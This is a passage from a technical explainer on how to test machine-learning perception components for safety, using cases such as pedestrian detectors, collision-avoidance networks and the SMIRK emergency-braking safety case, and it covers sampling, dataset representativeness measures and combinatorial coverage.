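Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number from each drive, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames from the same drive. ρ is 0 if a failure on one frame makes a failure on the other no more or less likely, and 1 if all the frames in a drive pass or fail together. The table shows the formula's results for three invented test sets with a correlation of 0.5.

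| Drives | Frames per drive | Total frames | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,818 |

If all 10,000 frames from the first 100 drives pass, a team that treats the frames as independent will claim a failure probability below 0.03 per cent. But the frames are equivalent to only 198 independent cases, which support a claim of only below about 1.5 per cent. Recording ten times as many frames on the same drives adds the equivalent of two cases, while spreading the original 10,000 frames over 1,000 drives adds more than 1,600.

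A test without failures gives no information about how failures cluster, so the team has to take a value for ρ from other tests. The cautious choice is to count each drive as one case. With 100 drives, this supports a limit of about 3 per cent.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) deals with the problem by counting one image per object, taken when the object first comes into the camera's view. That removes most of the repetition, although two pedestrians on the same street on the same evening still share their lighting. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the principle of operational testing, but it does mean that a team should spend its money on new drives.

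### Weighting thousands of small regions

A scenario such as "rainy night" covers a vast range of images, and a component may be right on one image and wrong on another that looks the same to a person. Dong and colleagues therefore apply the weighted sum to regions of input far smaller than an operating scenario. They build on an earlier version from *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), and demonstrate the method on a puzzle from the engineering company Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to sort points on a square into two classes. The demonstration counts both kinds of error. If the points stood for traffic lights, an engineer could instead count only the cases where red is mistaken for green, which are dangerous, and leave out the reverse, which would merely be annoying.

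1. They divide the square into 250 × 250 regions. Each region is slightly narrower than the smallest distance between two known points of different classes, so they assume that all the points in a region have the same correct label.
2. They estimate how often an input will fall in each region. A method called kernel density estimation replaces each known point with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps, so that regions near many points get a high probability.
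3. They label the regions. A region with known points takes their label. An empty region takes the label that the network itself most often gives to random points there. If a region contains known points of both classes, they assume the worst and set its failure rate to 1.
4. They draw random points within each region and record the share that the network gets wrong.
5. They multiply each region's failure rate by its probability and add up the products. They also combine the uncertainty of the separate estimates into an upper limit.

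The estimated failure probability was 0.489 per cent. Weighting all the regions equally gave 0.298 per cent. The first figure is higher because the network made most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, which lay in the part of the square where points were most common.

The upper limit, with 97.5 per cent confidence, was 0.490 per cent, which looks very precise for a network that got 1.8 per cent of its ordinary test points wrong. The limit accounts for random error in the estimates but not for mistakes in the assumptions behind them. If the network is consistently wrong throughout an empty region, step 3 gives the region the wrong label and step 4 finds no failures there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling rule is a strong assumption where such regions exist, and suggest paying people to label more inputs.

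The method needs changes for photographs, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image to a few numbers and estimate the operational profile from those. They then test small random changes to a sample of the images. The table shows their results for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training means training a network on images that a program has altered to mislead it.

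| Images | Training | Errors on the test set | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, an accuracy test favours ordinary training by nearly two to one, while the estimated failure probability favours adversarial training by more than three to one. Which measure predicts failures in use depends on whether real images vary in the same way as the random changes. Dong and colleagues assume that every small change within a region is equally likely, but the changes caused by a wet lens or a low sun may not be.

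The MNIST figures also warrant some caution because they are many times lower than the test error. The estimates appear to cover the whole collection, including the 60,000 images used to train the networks, and the compression step redraws each image with less detail. Both probably make the images easier to classify than new ones.

The method's underwater case study is a simulated vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment and then docks itself. A YOLO network has to recognise six objects, including an oil barrel and the docking cage. Dong and colleagues first worked out what a mistake could lead to by listing the ways each part of the vehicle might go wrong and linking them in a fault tree, a diagram that shows how failures of parts combine into an accident. For example, a wrong label can cause erratic steering and bring the vehicle too close to the equipment. Once engineers set a tolerable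 probability for the accident, they can use the tree to derive a limit for the network. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the tolerable probability on the record of human divers and remote operators, but they found few such data.

Adversarial training lowered the vehicle's estimated failure probability, even though the network's average precision on test images fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Use was spread fairly evenly across the regions, so weighting them by use made little difference.

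The ground vehicle was a real robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut its average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for the one-way sign. Dong and colleagues concluded that a loss this large can make a component less reliable overall. They give the failure probabilities for both vehicles only as curves, and neither case study compares the estimates with failures counted in later use. The closest they come to a check is on a medical decision tool with 11 inputs, where the method agreed with 100,000 random samples. This agreement supports the calculation but not the assumption about which small changes occur in practice.

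### Choosing which images to label

A fleet of cars can easily record millions of images, but someone has to mark the pedestrians in each one before it can be used as a test case. In medicine, a single label may require a biopsy. Teams therefore look for ways to estimate the failure probability from fewer labels.

If the team tests detector A on 10,000 labelled cases drawn at random, the standard error of the estimated failure probability (roughly its typical distance from the true value) is 0.147 percentage points. If the team instead samples each scenario separately and gives rainy nights 9 per cent of the labels instead of 3, and clear nights 20 per cent instead of 12, the standard error falls to 0.129. A random sample would need nearly 13,000 labels to match that. The gain comes from using fewer labels on clear days, when the detector is nearly always right. To find the best split, the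 team needs a rough idea of the failure rates beforehand.

Li and colleagues wanted the same kind of gain for images that nobody had sorted into scenarios. One option is to group the images by the network's confidence, the number it attaches to each answer. They found that this works very well when the network suits the place where it is used, but badly when it does not, because its confidence is then unreliable too. Since a poor fit is the reason for testing, they looked for a more robust method.

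Their method uses the values in the network's last internal layer. It picks a small set of images whose values are distributed as closely as possible to those of the whole unlabelled collection, and people label only that set. In experiments with three well-known types of network, the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision.

A representative sample contains few failures if the component is good. A network with 99 per cent accuracy will fail on about ten of 1,000 random cases, which gives its developers little to learn from. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, therefore deliberately search for failures, then correct the accuracy estimate for the bias this introduces.

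The DeepEST program picks its first image at random. For each later pick, there is a 0.8 probability that it favours images that look likely to cause a failure, given what it has already picked. Otherwise it picks at random, so that it does not keep sampling from one part of the data. It estimates the likelihood of failure from the network's confidence, the image's distance from the training data, or both. Because the probability of each pick is known, the program can correct for the bias. The principle is that an image with five times the usual chance of selection should count for a fifth as much.

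Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five combinations of network and dataset. Its accuracy estimates were about as precise as those of existing sampling methods, and often more so, and it found 5 to 30 times as many failures with the same number of labels. A team can therefore fill a test set with hard cases and still get an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, provided that it records the probability of selecting each case. Engineers who use their ingenuity to find difficult images, as Hawkins and colleagues recommend for verification data, cannot make this correction because they do not have those probabilities.

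Both methods choose from images that a team has already collected in the intended use, so they cannot pick images of a snowy evening if no car has recorded one. Halving the number of labels needed also makes up for little of the loss from correlated frames, which in the earlier example reduced 10,000 cases to the equivalent of 198 independent ones.

### Measuring whether a dataset matches the profile

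A team that claims to have a representative dataset needs some way to show it. The usual approach is to compare two sets of shares, the target shares in the operational profile and the observed shares in the dataset. EASA expects evidence of this kind from aviation companies, and it names the chi-squared test as one way to provide it. The test adds up the mismatches over all the scenarios:

χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

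If the total is larger than chance would normally produce, the dataset fails.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes an early trial of such tests in the ForMuLA report, which EASA and Collins Aerospace published in 2023. The component predicted the remaining useful life of a piece of equipment. The ForMuLA team mainly used chi-squared tests to compare how long aircraft spent in each phase of flight with the bell-shaped distributions in the design domain. According to Stefani and colleagues, the team reported that the test could reject data that looked like a match for the target, that the result depended on the chosen significance level, and that the test was less reliable when counts were small.

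Large counts cause a different problem, because χ² grows with the number of images even when the proportions stay the same. Suppose a dataset for detector A has 69 per cent clear days and 4 per cent rainy nights instead of 70 and 3, with the other two scenarios exactly right. With 2,000 images, χ² is about 7, below the usual cut-off of 7.8, and the dataset passes. With 10,000 images in the same proportions, χ² is about 35, and it fails. The larger dataset gives stronger evidence that the mismatch is real, but does not show whether it matters.

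Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, had this problem with 1.97 million rows of simulated data for each of two neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, one by turning and the other by climbing or descending. Even the time remaining until the aircraft would be closest failed the chi-squared test, although the simulation had spread it almost perfectly evenly. They attribute this to the size of the dataset. The rows are successive moments along simulated flights, so they are not independent, which also inflates χ².

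In place of the test they used two measures of how large a mismatch is. Cramér's V is √(χ²/n), which removes the effect of the number of rows. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D = sum of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

where P is the target share of a range of values and Q the observed share. Both measures are zero for a perfect match. The divergence rises steeply when the data leave a range nearly empty that the target says should be common. Stefani and colleagues rate a divergence below 0.05 or a V below 0.10 as excellent, and a divergence of 0.50 or a V of 0.40 as a failure. They took these limits from statistical convention, and no regulator has set them.

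| Quantity | Share of ranges with data | Divergence | Cramér's V as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Climbing or descending* | | | |
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.038 | 0.168 |
| Own rate of climb | 64.35% | 1.551 | 0.236 |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| *Turning* | | | |
| Distance to the other aircraft | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | 99.41% | 1.116 | 0.278 |
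| Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.160 | 0.556 |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 100% | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The altitude result shows why checking that every range of values appears is not enough. The data filled nearly 90 per cent of the ranges, but most data points lay within 500 feet of the aircraft's own altitude, while the target spread them up to 2,800 feet above and below it. Real near-collisions also happen at similar altitudes, so the data may have represented them better than the target did. Stefani and colleagues had no operational data and set the targets by judgement, which they say partly explains the poor ratings.

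The published values of V do not fit the published formula. When two distributions are close, the divergence is about half of V², so a divergence of 0.024 for distance implies a V of about 0.2, ten times the reported figure. Dividing χ² by one less than the number of ranges, as well as by n, would explain the difference. The rating for distance would drop from excellent to moderate under the published formula. If the same explanation holds for altitude, climb rate and bearing, they would fail by both measures, and most of the disagreement between the measures would disappear. The case against relying on chi-squared for very large datasets does not depend on these figures, but another team should recalculate V before adopting the limits.

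A more basic problem with fixed limits is that measures based only on the shares do not show whether the mismatch falls where the component is weak. The dataset with 4 per cent rainy nights has a V of 0.06 and a divergence of 0.001, both excellent, yet that one-point change reverses the choice between detectors A and B.

The total variation distance is easier to connect to safety. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, which equals the largest difference between the two probabilities of any group of scenarios. For the dataset with 4 per cent rainy nights, it is 0.01. A mismatch changes the failure probability by at most this distance multiplied by the gap between the component's highest and lowest failure rates. For detector A, the gap is 19 percentage points, so the error is at most 0.19 points. The actual error equals this limit, since A's failure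 probability comes out at 2.39 per cent instead of 2.2. A team can use the bound to decide how close a match it needs for a particular component.

### When engineers do not know the profile

All these comparisons need a target, and engineers seldom have a reliable one. Dong and colleagues assume that their data follow the operational profile, but concede that this may not hold in practice, because developers often collect balanced data when they do not yet know how people will use the component. The most serious objection to testing in proportion to use is that a company has to estimate the profile before release, using figures that may come from other vehicles, other towns or other years.

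This problem has partial solutions. A team does not need to label images to estimate a profile, so it can use large amounts of raw data. Dong and colleagues suggest starting from records of similar products, adjusting them with expert advice and updating the profile while the component is in use. Stefani and colleagues prefer to base the target on real operational data, then simulation, then a physical argument, then expert judgement, and they want the team to record which of these it used. Weather services, traffic counters and accident databases can supply some of the shares for road vehicles.

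Researchers at the University of Warwick try to carry the uncertainty through to the final figure. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues start with a prior guess at each scenario's share and treat it as if it rested on a small number of earlier observations, called its strength. They then combine it with the real observations:

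estimated share = (strength × guessed share + observed count) ÷ (strength + total observations)

Nobody can say exactly how much weight a guess deserves, so they vary the weight and report the distance between the dataset and the profile as a range instead of a single number.

Their example has 32 scenarios, made from two kinds each of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed, and an artificial test set of 1,600 cases. With the strength of the guess set between 5 and 20, the total variation distance was between 0.001 and 0.005. That is surprisingly small, because the researchers had deliberately given extra weight to bad weather, towns, night, heavy traffic and low speeds. The distance also grows almost exactly in proportion to the strength of the guess, and would be zero if that strength were zero. This would happen if the profile were estimated from the test set's own counts, in which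 case the example largely compared the test set with itself. The example illustrates the arithmetic but is not evidence that the method can detect an unrepresentative dataset.

The Warwick distances use the average estimate for each strength of the guess, so their range shows how much the result depends on the guess but not how much it depends on the number of observations. Suppose a team guessed that 3 per cent of pedestrian encounters happen on rainy nights, then watched 100 encounters and found five that did. Varying the strength of the guess from 5 to 20 moves the estimate only between 4.7 and 4.9 per cent, but five cases in 100 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent.

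A simpler precaution is to recalculate the failure probability over a range of plausible profiles. If rainy nights could make up anything from 1 to 6 per cent of use, with clear days taking up the difference, detector A's failure probability lies between 1.8 and 2.8 per cent and B's between 1.6 and 3.0 per cent. The team cannot tell which detector is more reliable, but it can say that A's failure probability is at most 2.8 per cent. The less the team knows about the profile, the wider these ranges become. If it knows nothing about the profile, it can say only that A's failure probability is between 1 and 20 per cent, where the upper limit is A's failure rate on rainy nights.

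## Testing every operating scenario to a minimum standard

A component's failure probability cannot exceed its failure rate in the worst operating scenario, whatever the operational profile. This is the argument for requiring a minimum standard in every scenario. If the failure rate is below 1 per cent in each one, the failure probability is below 1 per cent in a taxi fleet that works at night, in a family car in a dry country and in next winter's weather. The team therefore doesn't have to estimate the profile, but it must still list all the scenarios and find typical cases of each.

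There is also a moral argument for a minimum standard in every scenario, because a car's good record on clear days does not help a pedestrian on a rainy night. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020) make an engineering version of this argument in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*. They assume that a test set for a safety-critical component must contain every known relevant condition, and they focus on the result of each test rather than the aggregate.

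A team can combine this approach with testing in proportion to use. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends that machine-learning datasets contain enough examples of every operational situation, and that they match the expected proportions of those situations when a team evaluates operational performance.

### From the ODD to a list of scenarios

Engineers first describe the ODD by factors, such as weather, and give each factor a few levels, such as clear, rain and fog. A scenario combines one level from each factor, so multiplying the numbers of levels gives the number of scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a component that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 scenarios. A reviewer can use the list of scenarios to find specific gaps,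 such as the lack of any half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have gaps, and ask developers to identify them and explain why they do not undermine safety.

The choice of levels needs a justification because light and obstruction vary continuously. A single level called "night" puts a well-lit high street in the same scenario as an unlit lane. A detector that works on the high street but fails in the lane may then pass on its average performance across the two.

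*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a stop-sign detector whose operating scenarios vary by six factors. Rain, fog and the angle of glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign have three each, which gives 1,728 combinations. Domain experts set the range of each factor. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) recommends turning such a list into a dataset specification, which defines the conditions for collecting each group of data and whether the group is mandatory.

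Engineers then remove impossible combinations. Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch modelled a child crossing at a junction against the traffic lights. Their ten factors, including the time of day, the state of the road, the sky, and how well the child stood out from the background, produced 11,520 combinations. They added a rule that a wet or icy road always shows reflections, which removed 2,304 combinations and left 9,216. The rule was only an illustration, but reviewers should check such rules. If some wet roads show no reflections, this one has removed conditions that the car will meet.

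No list of factors describes everything that can happen on a road. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says it is impossible to enumerate every driving situation, and aims instead to cover all the essential scenarios in the original design.

### Setting a pass mark

Each scenario on the list needs a minimum performance requirement. Paterson and colleagues require the stop-sign detector to reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 throughout the ranges of all six factors. A team could also set a higher minimum where a failure does more harm, for instance on wet roads.

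Before the test, the team must also set the number of cases and the number of failures it will allow. Suppose the maker of the invented detector A limits the miss rate to 10 per cent in each of its four scenarios and tests each scenario on 200 independently chosen pedestrians. If the team allows up to 12 misses in a scenario, a detector with a true miss rate of 10 per cent or more there has at most about a 3 per cent chance of passing that scenario.

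| Scenario | True miss rate of A | Expected misses in 200 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1% | 2 | Over 99.9% |
| Rainy day | 2% | 4 | Over 99.9% |
| Clear night | 5% | 10 | 80% |
| Rainy night | 20% | 40 | Under 0.1% |

Detector A will almost certainly fail the rainy-night test. Its developers can improve it and test it again on fresh cases, or the car maker can take rainy nights out of the ODD and have the system switch itself off then. Detector A also has a one-in-five chance of failing the clear-night test, although its miss rate on clear nights is only half the limit. The team can reduce that risk by testing it on more clear-night cases.

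The test report should give the result for the worst scenario as well as the use-weighted average, because the worst result shows developers where to work next.

### Covering every pair of conditions

A team that cannot test 200 cases in each of 9,216 scenarios may not be able to test even one in each. Software testers have long shortened such lists with combinatorial testing, in which every pair of levels, or every group of three, appears in at least one test, rather than every full combination. They justify this with studies of conventional software, including spacecraft and medical software, in which many faults depended on only one or two factors. Learned components may not fail in the same way. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that ISO/PAS 21448 suggests combinatorial testing. That document is an early version of the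 car industry's standard for hazards that arise without any fault in the equipment.

If a pedestrian detector's operational design domain has five factors with two levels each, there are 2⁵ = 32 scenarios, but six test cases can cover every combination of levels for any two factors.

| Case | Time | Weather | Road | Pedestrian | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Night | Rain | Rural | Child | Partly hidden |
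| 2 | Night | Dry | Urban | Adult | Partly hidden |
| 3 | Night | Rain | Urban | Adult | Full |
| 4 | Day | Rain | Rural | Adult | Full |
| 5 | Day | Dry | Rural | Child | Full |
| 6 | Day | Dry | Urban | Child | Partly hidden |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their levels. Time and pedestrian, for example, give a child at night in case 1, an adult at night in cases 2 and 3, an adult by day in case 4 and a child by day in cases 5 and 6. There are ten pairs of columns, each with four combinations, so the six cases cover 40 combinations. They do not cover every combination of three levels, because no case has a child on a dry night. The easiest scenario, an adult in full view on a dry urban street by day, is also missing.

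The saving grows with the number of factors. In their junction example, Gladisch and colleagues needed 21 cases to cover all 321 possible pairs and 73 to cover every group of three. Covering every pair requires at least as many cases as there are combinations of the two factors with the most levels, because each case contains only one of those combinations. In the junction example, these factors had five and four levels, so the minimum was 20 cases.

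They also compared the method with random choice. On average, 21 randomly chosen cases missed about 28 pairs, and 50 missed about three. Even 100 cases sometimes missed one or two. Random choice from the list also covers pairs more easily than real driving does, because rare levels seldom occur together on the road.

A larger model of roads and lanes had 15 factors and 1.8 trillion combinations, but 420 test cases covered every pair of factor values. When the researchers added road friction as a sixteenth factor with four levels, they could keep those 420 cases. They needed 63 more if all the existing cases had normal friction, but if friction had varied at random, the existing cases nearly always covered the new pairs.

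The same software can measure the coverage of an existing dataset. Gladisch and colleagues tried it on Cityscapes, a collection of street images, and on a larger set from Audi. The images had no detailed records of weather or light, so the researchers used the presence or absence of each kind of object as the factors.

| Dataset | Images | Kinds of object | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 89.8% |
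| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 82.9% |
| Audi, training and validation | 10,557 | 38 | 96.4% |

A coverage of 89.8 per cent means little without the list of missing pairs, which a team can use to decide what to film next. The Cityscapes validation images, for example, contained no tunnels. The software also flagged the lack of images without the camera car, which was visible in every Cityscapes image, but this gap mattered less. Someone who knows the task still has to decide which gaps to fill.

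Other researchers have tried to build more of that knowledge into the method. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes one technique in which domain experts help limit the combinations, and another that ranks the factors by importance before generating tests for a lane detector. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used coverage to choose handwritten digits that tested a model more severely and training digits that made a model more robust.

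### The number of cases behind a failure rate

Covering the pairs gives almost no information about how often a component fails. Even if the six cases in the table were random draws, a detector that failed on 39 per cent of all pedestrians would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting all six right.

Under the zero-failure rule, a team needs 2,995 cases without a failure to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. Showing this separately in each of the 32 scenarios takes 32 × 2,995, or about 96,000 cases. A weaker claim needs fewer cases. If the team spreads its cases evenly over the 32 scenarios, half will be at night and a quarter on rainy nights, so the same cases can support claims about several groups at once.

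| The failure rate is below 0.1% for | Share of the cases in each group | Failure-free cases needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Each level of each factor | 1/2 | About 6,000 |
| Each pair of levels | 1/4 | About 12,000 |
| Each group of three levels | 1/8 | About 24,000 |
| Each full scenario | 1/32 | About 96,000 |

The claims that need less testing can hold even when a detector fails too often in one scenario. Each pair of levels covers eight scenarios, so a detector that fails 0.7 per cent of the time in one scenario and never in the others has an average failure rate below 0.1 per cent for every pair. Its failure rate in that one scenario is seven times the 0.1 per cent limit.

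Testing many scenarios at once also affects confidence in the result. If the team releases the component only when all 32 scenarios pass, 96,000 cases are enough for 95 per cent confidence that every scenario meets the minimum standard. A component that falls short in even one scenario has at most a 5 per cent chance of being released, because it would have to pass the test for that scenario.

The team needs more test cases if it judges the scenarios one at a time, keeping those that pass in the ODD and dropping the rest. If all 32 failure rates were exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one scenario passing by luck would be about 81 per cent. To keep 95 per cent confidence in all 32 results jointly, the team can divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by 32 (the Bonferroni correction). Each scenario then needs 6,459 failure-free cases, and the total rises to about 207,000.

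The zero-failure rule also rejects good components. A detector whose true failure rate is a tenth of the limit in every scenario has only about one chance in 14,500 of completing the 96,000 cases without a failure. Even at a hundredth of the limit, it fails the test more often than it passes. A team can allow a few failures in each scenario, but then it needs more cases. The 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign example would take more than five million cases even under the zero-failure rule. In practice, teams have to choose looser limits, fewer scenarios or claims about groups of scenarios.

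### SMIRK, an emergency brake with a published safety case

Few companies publish the full evidence for a safety-critical component, but this evidence is public for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its complete safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at York.

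They kept the ODD deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A radar picks up objects ahead, and if a collision is less than four seconds away, a YOLO network decides whether the object is a pedestrian. The requirements for the learned component included these limits:

- it identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 per cent;
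- it misses no more than 7 per cent of those within 50 metres;
- it makes no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.

Borg and colleagues grouped their data requirements under four headings that AMLAS also uses: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. The relevance requirements limited the images to roads within the ODD, seen from the position of the car's camera. The completeness requirements called for pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h, from every angle and partly out of view. The balance requirements called for enough samples of each sex and age to treat them fairly, and the accuracy requirements covered the labels.

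Borg and colleagues based the shares of children, men and women in their data on fatal accidents in Sweden, rather than making them equal or matching the shares on Swedish roads. The accident figures were 12 per cent children, 57 per cent men and 31 per cent women. The researchers raised the share of women to reduce a possible bias, and the final data contained 12.5 per cent children, 50 per cent men and 37.5 per cent women. This in effect weights the data by the harm accidents do, although the accident figures combine children with young people up to the age of 19.

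A separate team tested the component on 208,884 verification images and reported results for the whole set and eight subsets. The table gives the share of pedestrians for whom the component drew no box. The last column shows the results with a second network that rejects images that look unlike the training data.

| Subset of the verification images | Pedestrians | Missed by the detector | Missed with the second network added |
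|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 86,856 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Farther away, up to 80 m | 65,330 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Running | 56,846 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| At the edge of the image | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Male | 67,609 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Female | 67,569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Child | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The component did worst on people entering or leaving the camera's view. The detector missed 165 of them, the same as the total number of pedestrians it missed within 50 metres, so nearly everyone it missed in that range was probably entering or leaving the view. The 7 per cent limit applied to everyone within 50 metres together. People at the edge of the view were about 1 per cent of that group, so they barely affected the result. If the limit had applied to them separately, the component would have failed by a wide margin.

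Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met all its requirements, since no subset had its own pass mark. They described the result for partly visible pedestrians as expected and entered it in a log of known errors. They did check the results for children separately against the overall limits. Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the required range. Within 50 metres, the component missed only 0.8 per cent of children.

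The failure at the edge may do little harm in practice. A person who walks into view is often fully visible a few frames later, and the car began to brake in all 25 whole-system tests with a pedestrian. Still, the safety case would be stronger if it set a limit for these pedestrians and used this argument to justify it.

The subsets also show a drawback of the second network. Without it, the detector mistook too many cones, pyramids and other shapes for people. Adding it reduced false detections on the verification images from 0.21 to 0.015 per cent, well below the limit of 0.1 per cent, but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. Most of the additional missed pedestrians were male, and the only male adult in the verification images was a construction worker. The result is therefore not evidence about men in general, but it suggests that the network classified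 the worker as unlike anyone in its training data. This matters because a car on a country road may well encounter road workers.

The specification allowed at most 1 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images to contain two or more misses, but the results used a limit of 3 per cent. The second network's figure was 2.3 per cent, so the component passed under the 3 per cent limit but would have failed under the original one.

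The images are also less varied than one would expect from their number. They came from fewer than 1,900 simulated runs, about 110 images per run, and every child in them was the same computer-generated boy. Even with tens of thousands of images of him, the test cannot show how well the component recognises other children.

Borg and colleagues used combinatorial testing on the whole braking system. They reduced 2,430 combinations of starting position, distance, appearance, speed, direction and car speed to 25 scenarios, which they said covered every pair of values. But 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair, because six appearances and five directions alone make 30. Only one scenario in the published list has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it was one of the two that ended in a collision. The pedestrian started 20 metres away and the car was travelling at 16 metres per second,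 so it had barely begun to slow down when it hit her. In the other collision, braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. The component recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity in both cases, so more accurate recognition would not have prevented either collision.

### Filling the empty scenarios

A list of scenarios nearly always includes some with too few cases or none. The simplest remedy is to film the missing cases. Gladisch and colleagues suggest giving drivers the missing combinations as instructions, and Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on planning such trips to fill as many gaps as possible in the fewest kilometres. For example, one drive on a wet evening through a town with a school may fill several gaps.

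Some scenarios are too dangerous to film responsibly on a public road, such as a young child crossing in front of a fast car, an example Hawkins and colleagues mention. A team can stage the crossing on a test track with a dummy, but it must then show that using a dummy instead of a child does not affect the component's performance. A detector that recognises people partly by how they move their legs may be better or worse at detecting a stiff dummy than a child. Hawkins and colleagues also require teams to justify such differences when medical images are taken for a trial outside a hospital by staff without medical training.

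Developers can also alter real images. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of rotating chest X-rays one degree at a time for a classifier that has to tolerate rotations of up to 15 degrees. In their stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues make up for a shortage of heavy-rain images with synthetic ones. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures of rare combinations from written descriptions. Such pictures are easy to produce, but someone has to check that they match the descriptions.

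Paterson and colleagues ask for examples of every viable combination in the data that developers use. However, they write that the verification data "does not need to be balanced or complete" and should contain more of the realistic cases likely to cause trouble. This is hard to reconcile with a minimum standard for every scenario, because if the verification data leave a scenario out, nobody outside the development team has tested it. The original AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues is stricter and requires the verification evidence to show coverage of the relevant factors and their combinations.

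Simulation can supply any number of cases, including those that would injure someone on a real road. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a dataset called Adver-City, whose makers used a simulator to rebuild dangerous road layouts from accident reports and added fog and strong glare. But every simulator simplifies the world. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to identify the differences between the simulation and the real world, show that they do not matter for safety, and record the simulator's settings so that others can repeat the test. They add that the simulator may need its own approval process.

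A team can judge a simulator by comparing it with reality in conditions where both are available. If detector A misses 5 per cent of pedestrians on real clear nights and 5 per cent on simulated ones, and misses mostly the same kinds of people, the team has some reason to trust the simulator at night. The comparison does not show that the simulator draws rain correctly, and to check that, the team needs at least some real images of rainy nights. Adding more simulated cases does not help, because an error in how the simulator draws wet roads affects all of them.

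Borg and colleagues' tests were also limited because SMIRK's world contained only what someone had put there, apart from moving clouds. The only objects the component had to tell apart from people were simple shapes such as cubes and cones. The low rate of false detections therefore does not show how the brake would react to a deer, a road sign or a parked bicycle.

Highways News reported in November 2026 that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had published a common method for deciding whether a simulator is good enough to test automated vehicles (*First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*). The document, ISO/PAS 34506, covers the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Performance alone would not be enough, since a team can use an accurate simulator for conditions its makers never checked.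 Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, who co-led the work, said that strong research evidence supports the standard, but the article gives no figures on how well simulators that meet it predict results on real roads. Manufacturers can use the standard to support their evidence under UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving, which has its own requirements for showing that a test environment is credible.

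## The view that no test dataset can carry the safety claim alone

Showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent in each of 32 operating scenarios takes about 96,000 test cases, and the limits for some safety-critical systems are far lower. Some engineers therefore argue that a safety claim needs other evidence as well as a test dataset, because below some failure rate a test would take too long for anyone to carry out.

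Two papers set out the argument for conventional software in 1993, and it applies equally to learned components.

### One failure in a billion hours

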